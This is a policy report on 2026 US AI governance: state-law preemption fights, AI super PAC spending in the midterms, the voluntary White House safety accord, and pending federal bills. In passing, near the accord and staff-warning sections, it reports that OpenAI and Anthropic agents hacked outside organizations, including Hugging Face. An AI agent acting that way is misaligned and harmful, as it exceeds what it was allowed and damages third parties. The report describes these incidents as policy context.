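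Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a stronger bill. It would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design the models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The negotiators had published no text, and they still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

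| Attempt | Effect on state laws | Federal duties offered | Length of override | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | No enforcement of most AI-specific laws | None | 10 years, then 5 in the failed deal | Senate removed it 99–1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Override, with no agreed text released | None announced | Unknown | Negotiators left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding conditions | None | No legal override | In force, with few results |
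| White House framework, March 2026 | No state rules on AI development | Few | No end date given | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No laws "specifically regulating" model development | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | 3 years | Sponsors replaced its frontier safety part with the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties in three areas | Much the same, plus a power to halt deployment | Permanent | Not enacted; Trahan is rewriting it |
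| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override, with details unpublished | Duty of care, power to block releases | Unknown | Not enacted |

Supporters of preemption offered no federal duties in 2025, but by June 2026 they were offering audits, and by September some were discussing a power close to the release ban that California and New York had given up. The rival view predicts this shift, since public alarm had grown by 2026 even though the industry was also richer. The offers are limited evidence, because negotiators can promise a great deal in a draft that never passes. In late September, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), Congress seemed unlikely to act on AI safety before the elections, and the only AI measure with a plausible chance was a weak one on electricity costs.

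Preemption's supporters appear not to have repeated their 2025 maneuver with this year's defense bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators did try to add an antitrust exemption for AI. In November Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Trahan announced that her revised bill would use "floor preemption," which overrides weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in place. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, now describes the 2025 moratorium as a near disaster.

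### The case for one national rule

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but most died, and few concerned frontier models. Supporters of preemption say no company can keep up with fifty sets of rules. According to Bullock, however, the transparency provisions of the frontier laws passed in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical. Reporting deadlines differ between California and New York, but meeting both is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue.

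Whether preemption would help small firms depends on which state law it overrides. Start-ups fall below the $500 million threshold for the main duties in SB 53, so preempting that law would do little for them. California's training-data law has no size threshold, so it also covers start-ups and open-source developers. Sparing them that paperwork is a sensible goal, but Congress could do it without preempting any frontier safety law.

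A better argument for overriding state laws concerns interstate commerce. People in every state use the same models, so a rule written in California affects people in Ohio, who can't vote for California's legislators. If several states enacted conflicting training requirements, a developer might have to satisfy the strictest or stop serving some customers. Frontier safety laws haven't created that conflict, but the emergency shutdown powers California is now considering would affect users everywhere.

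The federal government can also do some things that states can't. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, police conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of auditors that approve everything. It could also set minimum standards for published safety plans. Bullock notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones document.

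National security gives Congress another reason to act. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model altogether. Commerce may have been right about the danger, but it used powers Congress had designed for other purposes, and the company had no proper way to contest the decision. A statute could give the government clear authority and developers a right of appeal.

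### The case against

These are all arguments for a good federal law, which Congress hasn't passed. In the US, only state legislatures have enacted duties for frontier developers, so suspending their power in the hope that Congress will act means having no such duties if it doesn't. Critics warn against a federal ceiling, which limits how strict state rules can be, without a federal floor, which sets a minimum that states may exceed. The 2025 moratorium would have restricted the states without setting any federal minimum.

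Even a federal law with real duties can do harm if it bars states from setting stricter rules, because it may stay in place long after its own rules have become inadequate. States can correct mistakes faster. Illinois required the audits that California had dropped, and Newsom started work on tougher rules within a year of signing SB 53. A permanent federal bar on stricter state rules, set in 2025, would have prevented both.

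States also give Congress tested ideas. The June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Trahan and Obernolte would have had less to copy, and Obernolte might have had less reason to offer anything in return.

Trahan adds that California's SB 53 has not driven AI companies out of the state, contrary to warnings that regulation would hand the lead to China. This is weak evidence, because SB 53 is a light law that took effect only in January. It counts against the claim that any state rule is ruinous, but it is little help in predicting how much a strict law would hurt companies.

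Bullock proposes overriding state AI laws one issue at a time. If Congress enacts federal audits, it can override state audit requirements and leave laws on children or discrimination alone. He thinks most AI safety advocates who opposed the June draft would support this narrower override or stop fighting it. Companies that want protection from every kind of state AI law would get much less from such a bargain.

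### A temporary override with duties

A moratorium on state AI laws with no federal standard to replace them rewards companies for delaying federal legislation. While it lasts, they have no AI-specific state rules to obey, and they keep that advantage as long as Congress does nothing. Blocking a federal bill is usually easier than passing one, so a company that opposed regulation would have little reason to compromise.

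The June draft would give companies different incentives. During the three-year override, they would have federal duties while CAISI hired staff and gained experience. When the override expired, states would regain their powers unless Congress renewed it. Companies that wanted to keep a single national standard would have to go back to Congress and might have to accept stronger rules in exchange.

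Temporary overrides don't always expire, though. In 1998 Congress passed a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access, which it extended several times and made permanent in 2016. Internet access taxes were never as controversial as AI, but the case shows how a temporary override can create beneficiaries who work to keep it.

An override could also take effect before the federal audits are ready. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the rules for auditors, and auditors would then have to apply for licenses and hire staff, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If audits took 18 months to begin, a three-year override would be half over before the first one. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was working.

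Three years may also be a long time if the industry's power is growing as fast as many advocates fear. If a state's policy window for a stronger law has a 10 percent chance of closing each year, it has a 73 percent chance of still being open when a three-year override ends. If the yearly chance of closing is 30 percent, that falls to 34 percent. People who expect the window to close soon therefore have the most to lose from even a temporary override, unless the federal duties they get in exchange are strong enough to be worth keeping permanently.

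## AI super PACs and the 2026 midterm elections

AI investors launched their first large election fund in August 2025, six weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws. They copied the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on the 2024 elections and got a law it wanted the following year. By November 2026, AI super PACs had spent about $79 million on congressional races, but most of the candidates they backed in close contests lost.

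### The crypto model

The crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are among the main donors to Fairshake, a super PAC that supports candidates of both parties. Molly White, a researcher who criticizes the technology industry, tracks the industry's political spending using federal election filings. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) reports that crypto super PACs, mainly Fairshake and its affiliates, spent $132.9 million on races for 67 congressional seats in 2024.

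The largest sum, $40.1 million, went into the Senate race in Ohio. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who held the seat, chaired the Senate Banking Committee and wanted stricter rules for crypto. He lost, and Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). That claim was doubtful, because Brown did much better than his party. He lost by less than 4 points on the day Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11.

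Politicians paid attention anyway. In July 2025 Congress passed the Genius Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The crypto industry had asked for the law, and many Democrats voted for it. Fear of Fairshake may have won some of those votes, but Trump also wanted the bill.

The crypto industry has done worse since. At the start of October, White (2026) reported in *Issue 110* that the Clarity Act, a broader bill on how regulators should treat crypto, fell far short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. A month later, Brown won Ohio's other Senate seat even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him, 60 percent more than in 2024. His win casts doubt on the view that crypto money caused his earlier defeat.

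### Who pays for the AI networks

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Its biggest donors also include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, as well as Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The network spends on Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and on Republicans through another, American Mission. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*.

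Reported totals for Leading the Future's fundraising differ depending on what they count. The network announced more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report updated in July, gives a figure of more than $75 million. The affiliates include Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

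Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in 2025. Carson is also president of ARI, the advocacy group that ran advertisements against the June preemption draft. Public First has a Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, a Republican arm, Defending Our Values, and a nonprofit, Public First Action.

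In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go toward elections. The Effective Altruism Forum post *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* says the gift may pay only for education and public awareness.

Even with this limit, Anthropic's money can indirectly increase election spending, because a nonprofit that uses it for educational campaigns can spend more of its other money on elections. Public First Action also received $30 million from undisclosed sources, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, so it is a dark-money group by the usual definition. It passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in one reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).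 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First another $1 million.

Anthropic may sincerely want regulation, and the opposing donors may sincerely fear it, but each camp is also trying to choose the people who will write rules for its own business. White told WYSU that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic."

The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Super PACs must report whom they pay, but if a recipient passes the money on, the report doesn't show who ended up with it. A watchdog group alleges that the arrangement breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept, and federal regulators have apparently not ruled on the allegation.

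The published totals also leave at least $25 million of the network's spending unexplained. The network had raised more than $75 million by the summer and had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. Yet all the groups that favor lighter AI regulation together spent only about $28 million on federal candidates, according to a count cited in *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026). The rest could have gone to state races, staff and general advertising about AI.

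### New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, entered the race for a Manhattan seat in Congress in October 2025. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary normally decides who wins the seat.

Leading the Future made Bores its main target. An early ad warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation." Another attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which many Democrats dislike for its work with immigration authorities, although Leading the Future had itself taken money from one of Palantir's founders. City & State (2026) reported that Bores sent the network a cease-and-desist letter alleging that the Palantir ad made false statements, but that Think Big, the affiliate that had already spent $326,000 on the ad, did not back down.

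The network had spent $1.1 million against Bores by February, when Public First spent its first $450,000 supporting him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the end of the race, Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future just over $8.1 million opposing him, according to Stan. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who favors AI regulation, spent another $3.3 million on Bores through his own super PAC, You Can Push Back. Three-quarters of the donations to Bores's own campaign came from outside the state, many from wealthy supporters of AI safety, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

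On June 23, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had been the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you."

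Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. Leading the Future therefore helped defeat one sponsor of the law, but another won the nomination. Public First also fell short of its goal, which was to show other politicians that a champion of regulation could win.

Leading the Future's attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin supports AI regulation, so he has an interest in people believing that the attacks backfired. The $18 million that Public First and Larsen spent promoting Bores explains his rise at least as well.

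News organizations published several totals for AI spending on the race.

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First |
| WYSU | Over $23 million | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Rogelberg | $27 million | $8 million from Leading the Future, $19 million from all super PACs that favor regulation |
| WYSU | Over $29 million | All AI and technology groups |

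The totals differ mostly because the sources include different groups. Stan's figures for the two main networks add up to about $23 million, and Larsen's super PAC brings the total to between $26 million and $27 million. Smaller groups, such as one funded by an Anthropic employee, may supply the rest. Sledge's total for what seem to be the same two networks is nearly $2 million lower than Stan's, perhaps because it leaves out an affiliated committee.

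White's tracker provides a rough check against the election filings. It shows $105.6 million of AI and crypto money in the Ohio and Nebraska Senate races and the race for New York's 12th District. About $64 million of that was for Ohio and about $14 million for Nebraska, which leaves between $27 million and $28 million for New York. The best estimate is therefore about $27 million for groups concerned mainly with AI, and about $23 million for the two networks alone.

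### The results in November

The two main AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). About $3 million, or 5 percent of their direct spending, had gone to contested general-election races, by the article's calculation. Campaign finance observers told The Intercept that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming.

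The AI super PACs' ads often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for Bellingcat, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big promoted a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA," while another ad praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior." Voters who responded to either message were not endorsing the industry's position on preemption.

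AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign, according to White. About $50 million benefited Democrats, with more than half of that spent in the New York primary. Transformer, a publication about AI politics, counted a total of $72.3 million. If only about $28 million of this came from groups that want lighter regulation, most of the money came from the other side. These figures don't fit the common picture of an industry united against regulation, even though Leading the Future raised far more than Public First.

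The table lists AI spending in nine competitive races. The figures come from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), except the higher South Carolina figure, which is from Stan.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million from Leading the Future's affiliates for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
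| Maine Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
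| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 from Larsen's super PAC for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that promotes AI. Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance, which has tech workers' support and wants strong regulation.

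Among competitive races in November, the industry spent the most in South Carolina, where it backed Darline Graham, the sister of the late Senator Lindsey Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First, whose own candidate in Alabama had also lost, then described the elections as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

Party probably explains these results better than AI does. Almost all the losers in the table were Republicans, and Democrats won control of both chambers. AI groups also supplied only a small part of the money spent to support these candidates. In Michigan, for example, the Republicans' main Senate super PAC spent $47 million, according to Gil. Nationally, AI groups spent $79 million, about half a percent of the more than $16 billion that candidates and political groups raised for the elections. This much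 money couldn't protect the industry's candidates from a national swing, but it might still help them in an ordinary year.

Some reports also made the AI industry's losses look larger by combining them with crypto's. The two industries' super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio.

### Votes on data centers

*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that voters decided 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers against the industry in November. More than 30 places in nine states approved moratoriums, bans or other limits. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Perry, Ohio, imposed financial and operating conditions on large data centers that seek tax breaks.

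Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis that Merchant cites. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger about data centers helped Democrats win.

These votes are better evidence of public hostility than the Senate races, because the ballot question concerned data centers and carried no party label. But they are limited evidence of public views on frontier AI regulation. Opponents mostly put measures on the ballot where they expected to win, so the 41 places aren't a fair sample of the country. Like the respondents in Gallup's poll, these voters may also have no opinion about model audits.

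### State races

The $79 million excludes races for governor and state legislature, even though states have passed all the binding American rules for frontier models. In a state legislative race, where campaigns are cheap and few voters know the candidates, a super PAC can dominate the advertising for much less money than in a U.S. Senate race.

Meta has concentrated on the states. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that the company set up Forge the Future for races in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow for Illinois, and put $20 million into a California committee and $45 million into another called American Tech Excellence. At the time of the tracker's count, the last two were dormant and all of Meta's committees together had spent only $1.9 million. Google and Meta also fund a super PAC that works on California's legislative races. Leading the Future gave money to a group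 supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) describes super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate trying to influence state races.

Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose transparency bill failed after the White House opposed it, campaigned against AI super PACs in his 2026 run for the state senate and won his primary in June. One race in Utah doesn't prove much, but it shows that a Republican could defy both the industry and a Republican White House on AI regulation and still win a primary.

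### What the money bought

The super PAC Fairshake told a crypto newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92 percent. White sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's side won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If Fairshake's money had made no difference and a coin toss had settled each competitive race, its side would still have won about 83 of the 92, or 90 percent.

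AI networks have padded their records in the same way. In March, American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on another Republican in Texas primaries. Both won more than half the vote, avoiding a runoff, which suggests their races were never close, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. In more competitive Democratic primaries in Illinois, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million and mostly lost, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune published.

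Research on campaigns suggests that even a real record of close wins would be hard to credit to advertising. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted a random subset of voters. Its best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for in a general election was zero. Contact months before the vote sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded by election day. By then, most voters know which party they prefer, and a leaflet or phone call rarely changes that.

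The study contains few tests of television advertising, on which super PACs spend heavily. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) found in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* that television ads win some votes and matter more in lower-profile races than in presidential ones. Persuasion is also easier in primaries, because all the candidates belong to the same party. The AI networks therefore had good reason to spend most of their money on primaries.

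Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PAC spending is partly a signal to other politicians, so winning seats may not be its main purpose. Leading the Future warns politicians that it will attack anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First promises to defend them. The warning could work even if the attacks persuaded few voters, as long as politicians believed the attacks had hurt a candidate. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, encouraged that belief in 2024 when he said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career."

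Leading the Future left Lasher alone, although he had co-sponsored the same law as Bores. This shows that the network wanted to deter legislators from leading the push for regulation. If it attacks only a bill's most prominent advocate, other legislators can still safely vote for regulation, but each has a reason to let someone else lead. A bill without a determined sponsor usually dies in committee, so this deterrence could be effective but hard to detect.

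The visible evidence so far suggests that the threat has not worked well. According to Sledge, candidates in the general election competed to look like the stronger supporter of AI regulation. Brown's return has also weakened the crypto example that the threat depends on. White says much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of it.

Spending on safe seats can still buy goodwill. The Intercept's Matt Sledge suggests that the aim may be to win a few friends in Congress, because a small number of members can be enough to stop a bill. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) supports part of this idea. In the experiment, an advocacy group asked congressional offices for meetings and told a random subset that the attendees were donors. Those offices were several times as likely as the others to offer a meeting with the member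 of Congress or a top aide.

Access doesn't always change votes. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed dozens of studies and found that contributions usually had no significant effect on how members voted. Those studies looked mostly at recorded votes and at direct donations, which the law caps at a few thousand dollars. A super PAC that spends $700,000 on one candidate may have more influence, especially over a committee decision that the public never hears about. A few grateful committee members may help AI companies that want Congress to do nothing more than a Senate seat would.

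### Money for 2028

Leading the Future ended the 2026 campaign with just over $20 million. According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but the network's other supporters may disagree. After Bores lost, Vlasto said the network would continue to back candidates who support a national framework. Newer groups also want a national framework, including Innovation Council Action, which Stan describes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Meta's committees may also have money left if they stayed dormant.

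The industry could easily replace the $79 million it spent, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of what either OpenAI or Anthropic is worth. Public hostility is harder to deal with. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) predicts that candidates opposed to AI will emerge in both parties. If they do, an endorsement from an AI super PAC could lose a politician more votes than the PAC's ads gain.

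Both parties are likely to hold open presidential primaries in 2028, since the Constitution bars Trump from a third term. These contests may offer AI donors better value than anything in 2026. Primary voters can't choose by party and early on know little about most candidates, so advertising is more likely to persuade them. Baumgartner and colleagues' results also suggest that the winner's position would matter more to the fate of an AI bill than that of any senator the industry could help elect.

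## The voluntary accord of September 2026 and the bills awaiting the new Congress

On September 29, 2026, five weeks before the elections, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety. It promises audits, but no law enforces it. A voluntary commitment can delay legislation by persuading people that companies are already handling the problem. It can also make legislation easier to pass, because companies that already hire auditors can hardly argue that audits are impossible.

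### What became of the 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight promises to the Biden White House. These included having insiders and outsiders test new models before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and publishing what their models could and couldn't do. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The original signers said they intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered much the same ground.

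*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average company earned about half the available points, and OpenAI did best, with 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores measure disclosure, a company with excellent but secret security would do badly, though outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept its promise.

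Congress didn't turn the commitments into law. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The commitments had more effect in California. Companies began publishing safety policies in the months after they made the commitments, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a policy and follow it. The commitments may therefore have helped prepare the state law. They may also have made it less demanding, since the easiest duties to pass were those the companies had already accepted.

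Economists argue that companies can prevent a law by volunteering for part of what it would require, which makes the law less worth campaigning for. Suppose binding audits would be worth $10 billion to the public, and a campaign for them would cost $3 billion in money and effort and have an even chance of success. The campaign's expected gain is $5 billion, so it is worthwhile. If companies volunteer for audits that are half as good, a law would add only $5 billion, and the expected gain falls to $2.5 billion, less than the campaign would cost. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) develops a model along these lines and tests it on toxic emissions from American factories. Emissions fell more in states where environmental groups had more members, and where the threat of regulation was presumably greater.

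In that example the voluntary audits do real good, even though they also block a better law. Other promises achieve less. King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a chemical industry program that then had no penalties for members who ignored it. Its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than nonmembers did.

### Warnings from company staff

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that several current and former employees of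 Anthropic and OpenAI went public with similar fears at about the same time.

Staff see unreleased models and internal test results, so legislators have reason to listen to them. Those who resign also usually give up a lot of money. But working at a lab doesn't make anyone good at forecasting extinction, and Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate.

The warnings came soon after OpenAI and Anthropic agents had hacked outside organizations. Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for more government oversight, as Colvin (2026) reported in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*. Trump called the danger a "HOAX" and described himself as "the only control" AI needs. On September 13, House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before it left for a six-week recess. That was more than two weeks before the companies signed the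 accord, so the accord can't explain why Congress passed nothing before the election.

### What the polls measure

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. It was 50 percent in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults. Concern hardly changed over those two years even though the industry grew enormously, which is some evidence against the view that public concern grows with the industry's power. However, the survey predates the hacks and resignations of 2026.

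In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question is better than most because it includes a tradeoff. But it combines safety with data security, so someone who mainly fears identity theft would give the same answer as someone who fears extinction.

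In a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 17 to 20, 2026, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). Only 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development. Many people apparently want AI to be safer but don't want its development slowed. Requiring audits of AI models would fit that preference better than a pause, though the poll included no question about audits.

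Advocacy groups' polls deserve more suspicion. Brendan Steinhauser's group, the Alliance for Secure AI, found that 81 percent of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*), but few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety.

AI still seems to rank below several other issues. Voters in November were angry about high prices and the war in Iran and worried about corruption, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), an Associated Press report. Trahan points to exit polls in which voters called AI and data centers a major factor in their choice for Congress. Both accounts could be right, because a voter can have several major reasons for their choice and may mention AI only when asked about it.

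The ranking matters because Congress has limited time. Democrats plan early votes to reverse cuts to Medicaid, which pays for poorer Americans' health care, and to restore tax credits for health insurance. Tom Suozzi, a centrist Democrat from New York, wants his party to spend 75 percent of its time on the cost of living and 25 percent on holding the administration to account. Given these priorities, an AI bill might do best if it addressed electricity prices, which are part of the cost of living.

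### The White House accord

The accord's signers were Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The Associated Press's report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), does not list Amazon or Microsoft, which joined the 2023 commitments.

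Each company promised to set up internal controls and have an independent external auditor check whether they worked. A committee of the company's board would evaluate the reports from internal and external auditors. The companies also said they would try to keep their AI tools from hacking other systems, which two of the companies had recently failed to do. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

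These are sensible steps, and a board that receives a bad audit can't say it didn't know. But the accord seems to leave the important choices to the company. By contrast, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had a federal office license the auditors, and the Illinois law makes audits compulsory. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies had already adopted or committed to some of the promised measures.

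Trump called the accord "morally binding." He said he might appoint about ten people to watch over AI safety and would soon name an official to oversee the agreement. The companies have apparently published no audits under it, though two months is a short time to hire an auditor and finish the work.

Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump promised the same day never to stifle the technology. He also had political ties to some of the people he was asking to police themselves. Brockman and his wife, for example, gave $25 million in 2025 to a super PAC aligned with him.

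A voluntary commitment can still have legal consequences. If a company advertises that independent auditors check its controls and they don't, a state attorney general could sue it for deceiving customers, so a cautious company might promise less. The law firm WilmerHale seems to have such risks in mind when it advises companies, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026), to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators.

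So far the accord hasn't satisfied the people who want a law. Democrats kept drafting bills that would require independent testing, and after their victory in November it mattered less that Republican leaders were satisfied with self-policing. The accord could still shape those bills, because companies can offer its four voluntary steps as a compromise and resist anything stronger.

### What Democrats plan to introduce

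Sponsors must reintroduce their bills in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the committees. Democrats are preparing bills on independent testing, legal liability and the electricity costs of data centers, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would give independent evaluators "embedded access" to the largest labs, so they could examine models during training, when several of the recent accidents happened. Developers would also have to report near misses, a requirement that would probably cover accidents like OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, which SB 53 missed. If a developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk adequately, the government could order specific fixes or pause the model.

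Trahan also plans a bill to make clear that companies can be responsible when their AI systems cause harm. It is often unclear whether a victim should sue the developer, the business that deployed an agent or the person who gave it instructions. Unlike mandatory testing, liability doesn't require officials to know in advance which tests matter, because a company that expects to pay for harm has its own reasons to find out. But the threat of liability is weak when nobody can trace the harm to a particular model, or when the damage would exceed the company's assets.

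Other proposals go further. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed permanently banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and creating a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, campaigned for an independent AI regulator.

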